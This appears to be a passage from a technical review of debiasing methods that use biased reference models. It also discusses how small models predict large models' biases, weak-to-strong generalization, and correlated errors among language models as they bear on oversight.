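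One of Garg and colleagues' datasets shows how demanding this is. They colored handwritten digits so that the color matched the class in 99.5 percent of 54,000 training images and conflicted with it in the other 270 or so. Their method sent 83.7 percent of the conflicting digits to "hard" branches and 98.7 percent of the matching digits to "easy" ones. If these rates held for the training images and the remaining matching digits all went to hard branches, those branches would contain about 700 matching digits and 230 conflicting ones.

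The formula assumes that the reference model departs from the bias equally often in both groups. In their Waterbirds example, Garg and colleagues get 72 percent, but less than half of Just Train Twice's error set on that dataset was bias-conflicting.

### Wrong labels, hard examples and rare classes

Garg and colleagues' derivation also assumes that every label is correct. If a bias-aligned example has a wrong label, a reference model that follows the bias will look mistaken on it. The table extends the example above by flipping a random share of the labels. An example counts as bias-conflicting if the bias conflicts with its true label.

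| Mislabeled share of the training data | Correctly labeled, bias-conflicting share of the error set | Mislabeled share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2% | 42% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 24% | 51% |

Repeating the error set also repeats the wrong labels in it. Just Train Twice used 50 copies of each error on CelebA. With that many copies and 5 percent of the labels wrong, about 30 percent of the new training set would be mislabeled. A product of experts has a similar problem, because it keeps pushing the main model toward the recorded label wherever the reference model confidently predicts a different one.

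These figures are calculated, and a limited search found no experiment that directly measured the damage for a weakened reference model. But there is reason to expect some damage. The loss from *Learning from Failure* is designed to ignore wrong labels, so the reference model will tend to have a high loss on mislabeled examples, which raises their weight. This effect is limited at first, because an example on which both models have a high loss gets a weight of only about one half. But if the main model memorizes the wrong label, its loss falls and the weight rises toward one.

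Hard examples can dilute the error set even more. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 examples contain no shortcut, so the reference model guesses and gets half of them wrong, adding 1,000 errors. If the rest of the data is as before, only 22 percent of the error set conflicts with the bias, even though every label is correct.

A rare kind of example can also end up among the errors when no feature is misleading. In another test by Garg and colleagues, the model separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data contained only 234 eights among 43,542 images. The hard branch for 5–9 received 71.4 percent of the eights in the test data. Garg and colleagues warn that severe class imbalance can spoil the hard branches, because even a small error rate in a large class can produce more misclassified examples than there are examples in the group they want to find.

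### Discarding useful examples

The reference model's correct answers are ambiguous too. When it labels an example correctly, reweighting and the product of experts assume that the main model would otherwise use the same shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER with two kinds of reference model: small models and models that saw only part of the input. In about a third to a half of the examples, the reference did not predict the main model's behavior, and the two models relied on clearly different parts of the text. They conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data.

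*Less is Better* (Wu and Gui, 2022) shows an MNLI pair for which the known biases suggest entailment or contradiction, but BERT answers "neutral". Wu and Gui think earlier methods lost in-distribution accuracy because they left out biased examples. Their method has no reference model and keeps every example at full weight. It compresses BERT's output into a few dimensions, chosen to keep information that all examples share, and trains the classifier on those. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2 to 71.3 percent, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5 percent. These results fit their explanation, but the method differs from reweighting in too many ways to isolate the cause.

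A less drastic remedy is to discount an example only if both models seem to solve it in the same way. *Guide the Learner* measures how strongly each word affects each model's prediction and calculates the similarity of the two patterns, from 0 to 1. It then mixes two losses:

loss = ρ · (product-of-experts loss) + α · (1 − ρ) · (ordinary loss)

Here ρ is the similarity, adjusted so that it moves toward 1 when the combined prediction is wrong. Confident mistakes by the reference therefore keep their usual effect. Suppose the combined prediction assigns the correct label a probability of 95 percent, but the similarity is only 0.3. With the MNLI settings, about two thirds of the weight then goes to the ordinary loss, so the main model still learns from the example.

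Over six runs, this method scored 68.1 percent on HANS, compared with 66.6 for the fixed mixture of Sanh and colleagues, and lost half a point on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric, it scored 67.0 percent, compared with 65.2 for the same reference without the similarity, but the standard deviations were about 2 points, so this gain could be chance. The type of reference made at least as much difference, since replacing TinyBERT with a BERT that saw only the claims had already raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 62.6 to 65.2 percent.

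### When the reference is too sure of itself

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right in 70 percent of the cases where it gives its answer a probability of 0.7. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* proves that a miscalibrated reference model can damage the main model, and reports that existing reference models are miscalibrated.

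In a product of experts, an overconfident reference model can teach the main model the reverse of the bias. Suppose a clue points to the right one of three labels 65 percent of the time, and the rest of the input carries no information about the label. A calibrated reference gives the indicated label 65 percent and the others 17.5 percent each. This already fits the data, so the main model does best by giving every label one third. An overconfident reference gives the indicated label 95 percent and the others 2.5 percent each. For the product to fit the data, the main model must then give the indicated label about 5 percent and the others about 48 percent each. When the main model is used alone, it therefore favors the labels that the clue does not indicate.

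The selection rule of Utama and colleagues nearly requires an overconfident reference model, because it combines 60 to 70 percent accuracy with an average confidence of at least 84 percent. The reference model must make confident predictions to influence the main model, but that much confidence at this accuracy conflicts with calibration.

*Uncertainty Calibration* adds a step that corrects the reference model's probabilities before the main model uses them. On language inference and fact checking, the calibrated methods were consistently more accurate on data from other sources than the same methods without calibration. But calibration can't show which of the reference model's correct answers rest on a shortcut.

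### Different biases, different capacities

A small model also doesn't learn every bias equally well. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* tested this in 2022 for five known biases. For each bias, the researchers trained reference models of several sizes only on examples with it. They trained BERT-base, the main model, in a product of experts with each reference and tested it on examples where the bias gives the wrong label. The table shows the main model's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The "simple" reference is a logistic regression for MNLI and a small neural network for FEVER.

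| Bias | No reference | Simple | BERT-tiny | BERT-mini | BERT-small | BERT-medium | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all hypothesis words in the premise | 28.6 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| MNLI, hypothesis is a stretch of the premise | 14.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| MNLI, negation in the hypothesis | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 60.8 |
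| FEVER, claim alone | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| FEVER, evidence alone | 88.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 |

The best size for the reference model ranges from a logistic regression to BERT-base. For negation, no reference clearly helped, and using BERT-base lowered accuracy by 16 points. Detecting negation only requires spotting a few words, so a larger model has plenty of capacity left to learn the real task. Judging a claim without its evidence may require more knowledge of language. Some of the other differences are no larger than the variation between runs, especially in the second row, where the standard deviations reach 7.6 points.

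The FEVER tests are also partly circular. The researchers used a fine-tuned BERT-base, given only the claim or only the evidence, to decide which examples had the bias and which belonged in the test. BERT-base did best on claims, possibly because it resembles the model that defined the test, although BERT-tiny did best on evidence under the same procedure.

When Sanh and colleagues varied the size of the reference model, larger ones made the main model avoid correct answers. That did not happen here, even with BERT-base as the reference model, perhaps because each reference model had trained only on examples with one bias.

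The proposed remedy is to choose the best size for each bias and combine the resulting references. On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 69.1 percent on one version and from 65.3 to 73.5 percent on another. On HANS, it rose from 63.1 to 70.6 percent, about the same as the 70.5 percent achieved by confidence regularization, which also kept MNLI accuracy three points higher.

Using more references does not always help. Training against the negation reference alone lowered accuracy on HANS, which contains no examples of the negation bias, from 63.1 to 59.9 percent. The drop is about as large as the variation between runs, but it suggests that correcting one bias can interfere with correcting another. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure works only for known biases, because choosing the size requires a test for each bias.

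### Bias experts

In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual reference models have a different flaw, because they choose among several labels at once. The label probabilities must sum to one, so evidence against two of three labels raises the probability of the third. For example, a reference model may learn that shared words suggest entailment and "not" suggests contradiction. It can then confidently label a pair with neither clue as neutral. When that label is correct, the main model learns less from the pair, even though the pair has no clue that points to neutral.

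In earlier theoretical work, having more classes reduces overfitting. That is normally an advantage, but a biased reference is supposed to overfit to the bias. On MNLI and FEVER, models that chose among all the labels became confident more slowly on bias-aligned examples, and sooner on bias-conflicting ones, than models that answered a yes-or-no question about one label. A biased reference should do the opposite.

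Their remedy is one small reference model per label, called a bias expert. For MNLI, one TinyBERT separates contradiction from everything else, another does the same for entailment and a third for neutral. An ordinary TinyBERT first gives each example a score q, which is high if the example is easy. Each expert then trains with these weights:

examples with the expert's label: q^α

all other examples: (1 − q)^α

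The contradiction expert's training therefore gives more weight to easy contradictions and to hard examples of the other labels, which should teach it the shortcut for contradiction but not those for the other labels. The effect is mild, since with α = 0.2, the value for MNLI, an easy contradiction with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.98 and an equally easy entailment gets 0.63. The experts' combined prediction is then the reference in a product of experts, with the ordinary loss added as Sanh and colleagues did.

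The table shows the contribution of each part, in percent.

| Reference | MNLI | HANS, bias-aligned | HANS, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary TinyBERTs | 83.1 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| With example weights only | 83.0 | 94.4 | 42.7 |
| With one expert per label only | 82.8 | 94.9 | 45.0 |
| Both | 82.7 | 93.5 | 51.8 |

Separate experts alone add 3.6 points on the bias-conflicting half and the weights alone add 1.3, but together they add 10.4. Accuracy on the bias-aligned half falls by only a point, so the gain is not just a shift away from answering "entailment". When Jeon and colleagues trained the experts for only 10,000 steps, the main model matched the 83.3 percent of Sanh and colleagues on MNLI and scored 71.0 percent on HANS instead of 67.9. This is the clearest evidence that the experts are better references, because they improve accuracy on HANS without lowering it on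 MNLI.

The number of labels is less clearly the reason. Quora Question Pairs has only two labels, so the argument about competing labels hardly applies, yet accuracy on PAWS was 58.1 percent with bias experts and 46.4 percent with Sanh and colleagues' method. The example weights probably account for most of this gain, which is larger than those on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. Accuracy on the ordinary Quora data fell by 1.2 points. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that α is hard to choose without a test for the bias. For MNLI, they used the value beyond which accuracy on HANS began to fall.

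### What remains inside the main model

Even a reference model that captures the right bias may not remove it from the main model. Mendelson and Belinkov found this using linear classifiers, called probes, that detected word overlap from only the vector that BERT passes to its output layer for each sentence pair. Half of the pairs had complete overlap, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing, so how quickly it learns was also measured. The probe trains on a small part of the data, predicts the next part, trains on that too, and so on. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to a total, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. Compression is the total for guessing, at one bit per pair, divided by the probe's total. For about 18,500 pairs, a compression of 3.2 means a total of roughly 5,800 bits, and 4.8 means roughly 3,900. Higher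 compression means the information is easier to extract.

| BERT model, trained on MNLI | Compression | HANS, bias-conflicting overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Small-sample reference, squared weights | 4.1 | 57.1% |
| Small-sample reference, confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| TinyBERT reference, product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% |
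| TinyBERT reference, squared weights | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Overlap is easier to extract from every debiased model in the table than from ordinary BERT. Raising the power in the weights from 1 to 4 strengthens the debiasing, and compression rose with each increase. The effect seems specific to the bias, since the debiased models differed little from ordinary BERT on nine tests of other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length.

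Mendelson and Belinkov go further and claim that the better a method works, the more it exposes the bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. They correlated compression with improvement on challenge data for seven combinations of bias and dataset. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but each covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5 percent level by itself. The seventh, for negation on MNLI, was −0.26, with some models exposing negation more without improving on the hard test set. Two debiased models trained on SNLI also did better than ordinary BERT on HANS even though overlap was harder to extract from them.

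A probe shows that information is present in a model's representations, but not whether the model uses it to choose a label. The debiased models rely less on overlap, since they get more of the bias-conflicting pairs right. They may need to detect overlap to discount it. Negation is part of a sentence's meaning, so a good model should represent it. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise say that easier extraction is not necessarily bad. But the finding does show that better scores on HANS don't prove a model no longer encodes the bias. Training a new output layer on these representations with biased data might well bring the shortcut back.

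### Checking what the errors mean

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether a reference model's errors reflect a bias.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bias | Exactly which errors conflict with the bias | Whether real biases, which are less regular, behave the same way |
| Challenge set | Whether the model follows one named bias | Other biases, and the causes of errors in the training data |
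| Partial-input model | Which examples a model can solve without the full input | Biases that involve both parts of the input, and whether the main model uses the same clue |
| Manual inspection | Wrong labels, ambiguous examples and unexpected patterns | Patterns that the reader does not recognize |

Of these, only a planted bias, such as the label code of Utama and colleagues, has a true answer that is known in advance. It would also be the easiest way to study wrong labels, because a researcher can flip some labels at the same time and count how many end up in the error set. But a planted bias is so easy to learn that the reference model looks more precise than it would on ordinary data.

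TinyBERT's results on HANS are strong evidence that it follows the overlap bias, but they don't explain why it fails on an MNLI pair with little overlap.

A hypothesis-only model can identify examples with a giveaway word, but it cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis because it never sees the premise. Its correct answers also don't prove that a model given the full input takes the shortcut, an inference that Amirkhani and Pilehvar warn against.

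Reading the errors is slow, but it is the only check in the table that can find a wrong label in real data. Its main weakness is that it doesn't compare the errors with correct predictions, as with the shared words in TinyBERT's mistaken entailments. A reader can add this comparison by labeling a random mix of errors and correct predictions without knowing which is which. This measures how much more often the suspected clue occurs among the errors and how many of the errors are mislabeled examples.

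## What small models show about the biases of large ones

Suppose a small model follows a shortcut in its training data. A researcher might draw three conclusions about a larger model trained on the same data:

- Presence: the large model follows the shortcut too.
- Strength: the large model follows it about as often.
- Absence: if the small model doesn't follow some other shortcut, neither does the large one.

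The word-overlap bias in MNLI suggests that a small model can show whether a larger model has a bias, but not how strong it is. TinyBERT got almost none of the bias-conflicting HANS pairs right, while ordinary BERT-base got about a quarter. BERT-base therefore has the bias too, but a forecast based on TinyBERT would have exaggerated it. The bias was weaker still in the RoBERTa-large model that Wang and colleagues tested.

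Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared reference models with main models and found that a large model's behavior on a single example is harder to predict.

### How models of different sizes respond to the same data

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether a change in the training data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models from scratch on each of ten training sets. Six were samples from sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and a general mixture. Algorithms selected the other four from web text, and one of these was deliberately made up of the examples that hurt performance most.

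The models had between about 40 million and 760 million parameters. Each trained on the amount of text considered optimal for its size, so the smaller models trained on less. Khaddaj and colleagues measured every model's loss on six test sets. Two were broad text collections, and the other four were benchmarks of reading comprehension, trivia, word prediction and choosing the right ending for a passage.

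For each test set, this gives ten losses for the small models and ten for the large ones. When the small models had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute than the largest models, the two sets of losses generally correlated highly, so a training set that was better for the small model was usually better for the large one. An appendix describes this small model as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the exact gap is uncertain. With the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD (the reading comprehension test) and TriviaQA.

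Two models' losses can be highly correlated even when the models make different errors. Suppose three training sets give a small model losses of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6, and a large model losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. The correlation is perfect, but the large model is better throughout and its loss falls only half as much with each change of training set. The two models could also fail on different questions. A high correlation therefore supports predictions about which data will help or hurt a large model, but not about how much.

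By the same reasoning, data that strengthens a shortcut in a small model will probably strengthen it in a large one, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this. Their training sets differ as much as Wikipedia and computer documentation do, while a dataset bias such as negation in MNLI is much subtler. Their largest model, limited by an academic budget, is also small by current standards.

How closely the losses of small and large models agreed on individual examples depended on the test. Agreement was high for most examples in HellaSwag, which tests models on passage endings, but lower for SQuAD. A small model can therefore predict how the average loss will change without predicting which examples will change.

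On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still correlated highly with those of the large models. This is possible because loss depends on probabilities. If better data raises the probability of the right answer from 0.15 to 0.22 among four options, the loss falls even though the model still chooses a wrong answer. A bias can likewise affect a small model's probabilities without changing its answers, so a check for bias should examine both.

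How small a model can be also depends on its use. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image influenced an image classifier's predictions, then used these estimates to predict the largest classifier's losses when trained on different subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 using estimates from the largest classifier and 0.19 using estimates from one about 1,000 times smaller. The small model did nearly as well as the large one, though both correlations were weak. When they used small language models to select training text for a large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

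### A bias that is stronger in the larger model

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a bias that grew with model size. They used Waterbirds and the CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, and they knew every training image's group. They divided each image's loss by its group's share of the training data:

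loss = average over all images of (image's loss / share of its group)

All four groups, including blond men, then count equally. The CelebA experiments used image networks with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments used linear classifiers trained on between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed pretrained network. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
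|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training images | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training images | 0 | 42.4 at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. A researcher who studied only the smallest CelebA network would have greatly underestimated how often a larger one fails on the worst group.

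The explanation involves how much a model can memorize. When all four groups count equally, a model that uses only the shortcut gets half of the weighted training data wrong. A small model can't memorize the bias-conflicting images, so it has to learn the intended feature to lower its loss. A large model can fit every training image either by using the shortcut and memorizing the bias-conflicting images, or by using the intended feature and memorizing the images in which that feature is unclear.

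Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors whichever solution needs less memorization. In one of their synthetic datasets, 300 of 3,000 examples were bias-conflicting, so a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize those 300. If the intended feature were unclear in a fifth of all examples, a model that relies on that feature would have to memorize 600, so training would favor the shortcut.

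They prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose input includes many noise features, which it can use to memorize individual examples. Of all the classifiers that fit the training data, training selects the one with the smallest weights w, and memorizing an example makes the weights larger. For a fixed amount of noise, the squared size of the weights satisfies

using only the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · (number of bias-conflicting examples)

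using only the intended feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c · (number of all examples)

where a, b and c are positive constants. When bias-conflicting examples are rare enough, the shortcut gives the smaller weights. The theorem covers an extreme case, with at most one bias-conflicting example in about 2,000, but the experiments show the same tendency with less extreme data.

In this linear setting, weighting the groups equally doesn't help a model that can fit all the training data. The weights affect how much each error adds to the training loss, and a model with no training errors has zero training loss on every group.

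Removing data reduced worst-group error more than weighting it did. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded CelebA images until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4 percent of the data. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the small network trained on all the weighted data. The two networks had almost the same average error. When the groups were balanced by removing data, larger models had lower worst-group error, so the effect of size depends on the data and the training method.

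Without group weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so these experiments don't show that large models are generally more biased. They are relevant to methods that give an error set extra weight, because a main model with enough capacity can memorize those examples and keep the shortcut. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice did badly with long training and a weak penalty on large parameter values.

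*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies ordinary training, without group weights. It proves a trade-off between reliance on a misleading feature and test loss on data from the training distribution, so relying on the feature can improve performance on such data. A large model's better accuracy on this data is therefore not evidence that it has stopped relying on the feature.

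### When a small model misleads

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) examine how far researchers can generalize from cheap experiments to expensive models. They call a small model a proxy if it follows the large model's training recipe with much less compute. The quantity of interest is the effect of some change to the recipe:

effect = expected outcome with the change − expected outcome without it

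To study a dataset bias, researchers might add biased examples and measure how accuracy changes on a challenge set. They can measure this effect well in small models because they have enough compute to train many of them. The main risk is that the effect differs in the large model.

Some extrapolations from small models to large ones work well. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Others fail when something besides size changes. Several studies report that rules relating performance to model and dataset size hold only for a fixed mixture of training data, and small models used to select training data can become unreliable when other training settings change.

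Designers of biased reference models often change the training recipe on purpose. Utama and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs on the same 2,000 examples, while their main model trained on the whole dataset. König and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in privacy research. Researchers often fine-tune a model on private text for several epochs to learn how much it would memorize if it saw the text once during pretraining. Repetition increases memorization, so the experiment overestimates how much private text would leak. A reference model trained repeatedly on a small sample could likewise exaggerate a bias, which would help researchers find the bias but not estimate its strength in the main model.

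A small model's lack of a bias is even weaker evidence about a large one. König and colleagues point out that researchers can't study a behavior that emerges only above some scale with models below that scale. For example, a model that can't recognize the user's opinion can't have a bias toward repeating it. The earlier experiments with FEVER also support this, since BERT-base, the largest reference model tested, worked best against the bias in the wording of claims.

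Testing several small models does not remove this problem. They might all be too small to show the bias, or they might follow a trend that changes at larger sizes. König and colleagues conclude that small models alone can't establish whether their results extend to larger ones, so answering that question requires experiments at a larger scale.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

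A biased reference model shows a stronger model what to avoid. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead trained strong models to reproduce a weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. The weak model stood in for human supervisors, who may one day have to oversee models whose work they can't fully evaluate.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then let it label new examples.
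2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (large model with correct labels − weak model)

In one experiment on ImageNet, the weak model was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and the large model trained on correct labels 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5 percent of the gap. A larger recovered share doesn't always mean a better model. A less capable student in the same experiment recovered 57.8 percent of its gap but was right only 60.7 percent of the time, because its upper limit was 63.7 percent.

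The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
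| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Large models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperform the weaker model. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already has much of the knowledge the task requires, so the weak labels only have to bring it out.

Adding a loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, improved results on the language datasets. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. No method worked well on every task. For chess, it helped to have the weak model supervise a slightly larger model first, which then labeled examples for the next one. For the preference data, further training on the text of the answers, without the preferences,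 added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered.

Burns and colleagues describe their setting as an especially difficult debiasing problem, because the bias in the labels is unknown. They also tried two tools used with biased reference models. One trains the student toward the product of its own probabilities and those of the weak model. It worked on two language datasets, but less well than the confidence loss. The other, generalized cross-entropy, which *Learning from Failure* uses to make its reference model more biased, did not help.

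### Which errors does the student copy?

If the student copied every label, it would match its supervisor's accuracy and recover none of the gap. In practice, students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the two shared some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the training data once.

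Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though training rewarded them for repeating those mistakes. This is evidence against assuming that a large model shares a small model's errors. Autoguidance relies on a similar assumption about image generators, and measurements by Backour and colleagues only partly supported it.

Training on flawed labels can also make correct information easier to extract. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on correct labels to predict the answer from the large model's internal representations. The classifiers' average accuracy was 72 percent before the large model was fine-tuned on weak labels and 78 percent afterward, compared with 82 percent for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. A model's biased answers therefore don't show that it lacks the information to answer correctly.

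An important objection to the analogy is that small models and people make different mistakes. Language models learn from so much human writing that a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. They may have avoided their supervisors' mistakes only because those mistakes were hard to copy.

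Burns and colleagues raised this objection and tested how much the kind of error matters. They created sets of labels that were wrong equally often but on different examples. The student could often ignore random errors and learn the correct pattern, but it learned the errors quickly when they fell on the longest examples. In another test, they put the weak model's answer into the prompt as an opinion, which the student could trivially copy. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap instead of about 20 percent, and the confidence loss recovered about 5 percent instead of about 80 percent.

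These tests support the objection. Human errors are often systematic, as the preference for long answers shows, so they may resemble the errors tied to length more than random ones. The most encouraging results may therefore overstate how well a strong model would do with human supervision. Burns and colleagues accept that this could inflate their results, but reply that earlier experiments had people supervise models weaker than themselves, while theirs at least includes the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong student. They propose making the comparison more realistic, for example by having third-graders label data for a strong model.

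They also acknowledge that the students may have seen similar tasks, solved by people, during pretraining. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this, because its students had learned from images without class labels and still outperformed their supervisor.

Later theory suggests that a good supervisor differs from a good biased reference. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and calibration. It concludes that the student must not train so long that it overfits the weak labels, and that the weak model must generalize well and be well calibrated. The BERT model that Utama and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples would meet neither requirement for the weak model, since they chose it for its moderate accuracy and very high confidence.

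### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

A weak supervisor is also more useful if it knows things the student doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

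Suppose two models each get 70 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both choose the right answer 49 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 52 percent. If they agree on 76 percent of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen answers.

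Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. But Goel and colleagues also found that, among widely used language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second model will be less useful for detecting the first one's errors, even if both are highly accurate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger sample. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

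| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture, more accurate models shared more errors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement when the other model had average accuracy. The increase was larger when the other model was more accurate than average.

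Part of this trend could come from the questions. Strong models answer easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may fall mostly on questions with one tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models may also both give the right answer and appear to share a mistake. Mislabeled examples cause a similar problem in the error set of a biased reference model. The trend is good evidence that the recorded errors of capable models are becoming more similar, but not that these models all follow the same shortcuts.

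*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that attributes similar behavior across model families to shared training text, training on other models' outputs, and similar alignment methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from an earlier study. A surprising event makes every reasonable forecast look wrong in the same direction, so the choice of questions can affect these correlations. The result also doesn't show whether models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

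Some biases do not grow with model size. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine favored models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent.

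After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and a judge's scores was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. For two Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it was 0.65 and 0.45. Testing the small judges would have correctly indicated that the large ones had this bias but overestimated its strength, much as TinyBERT did with word overlap.

Kim and colleagues also found that models of similar size share more errors than models of different sizes. A small reference model may therefore miss errors that large models share, which are also the errors a second large model is least likely to catch.
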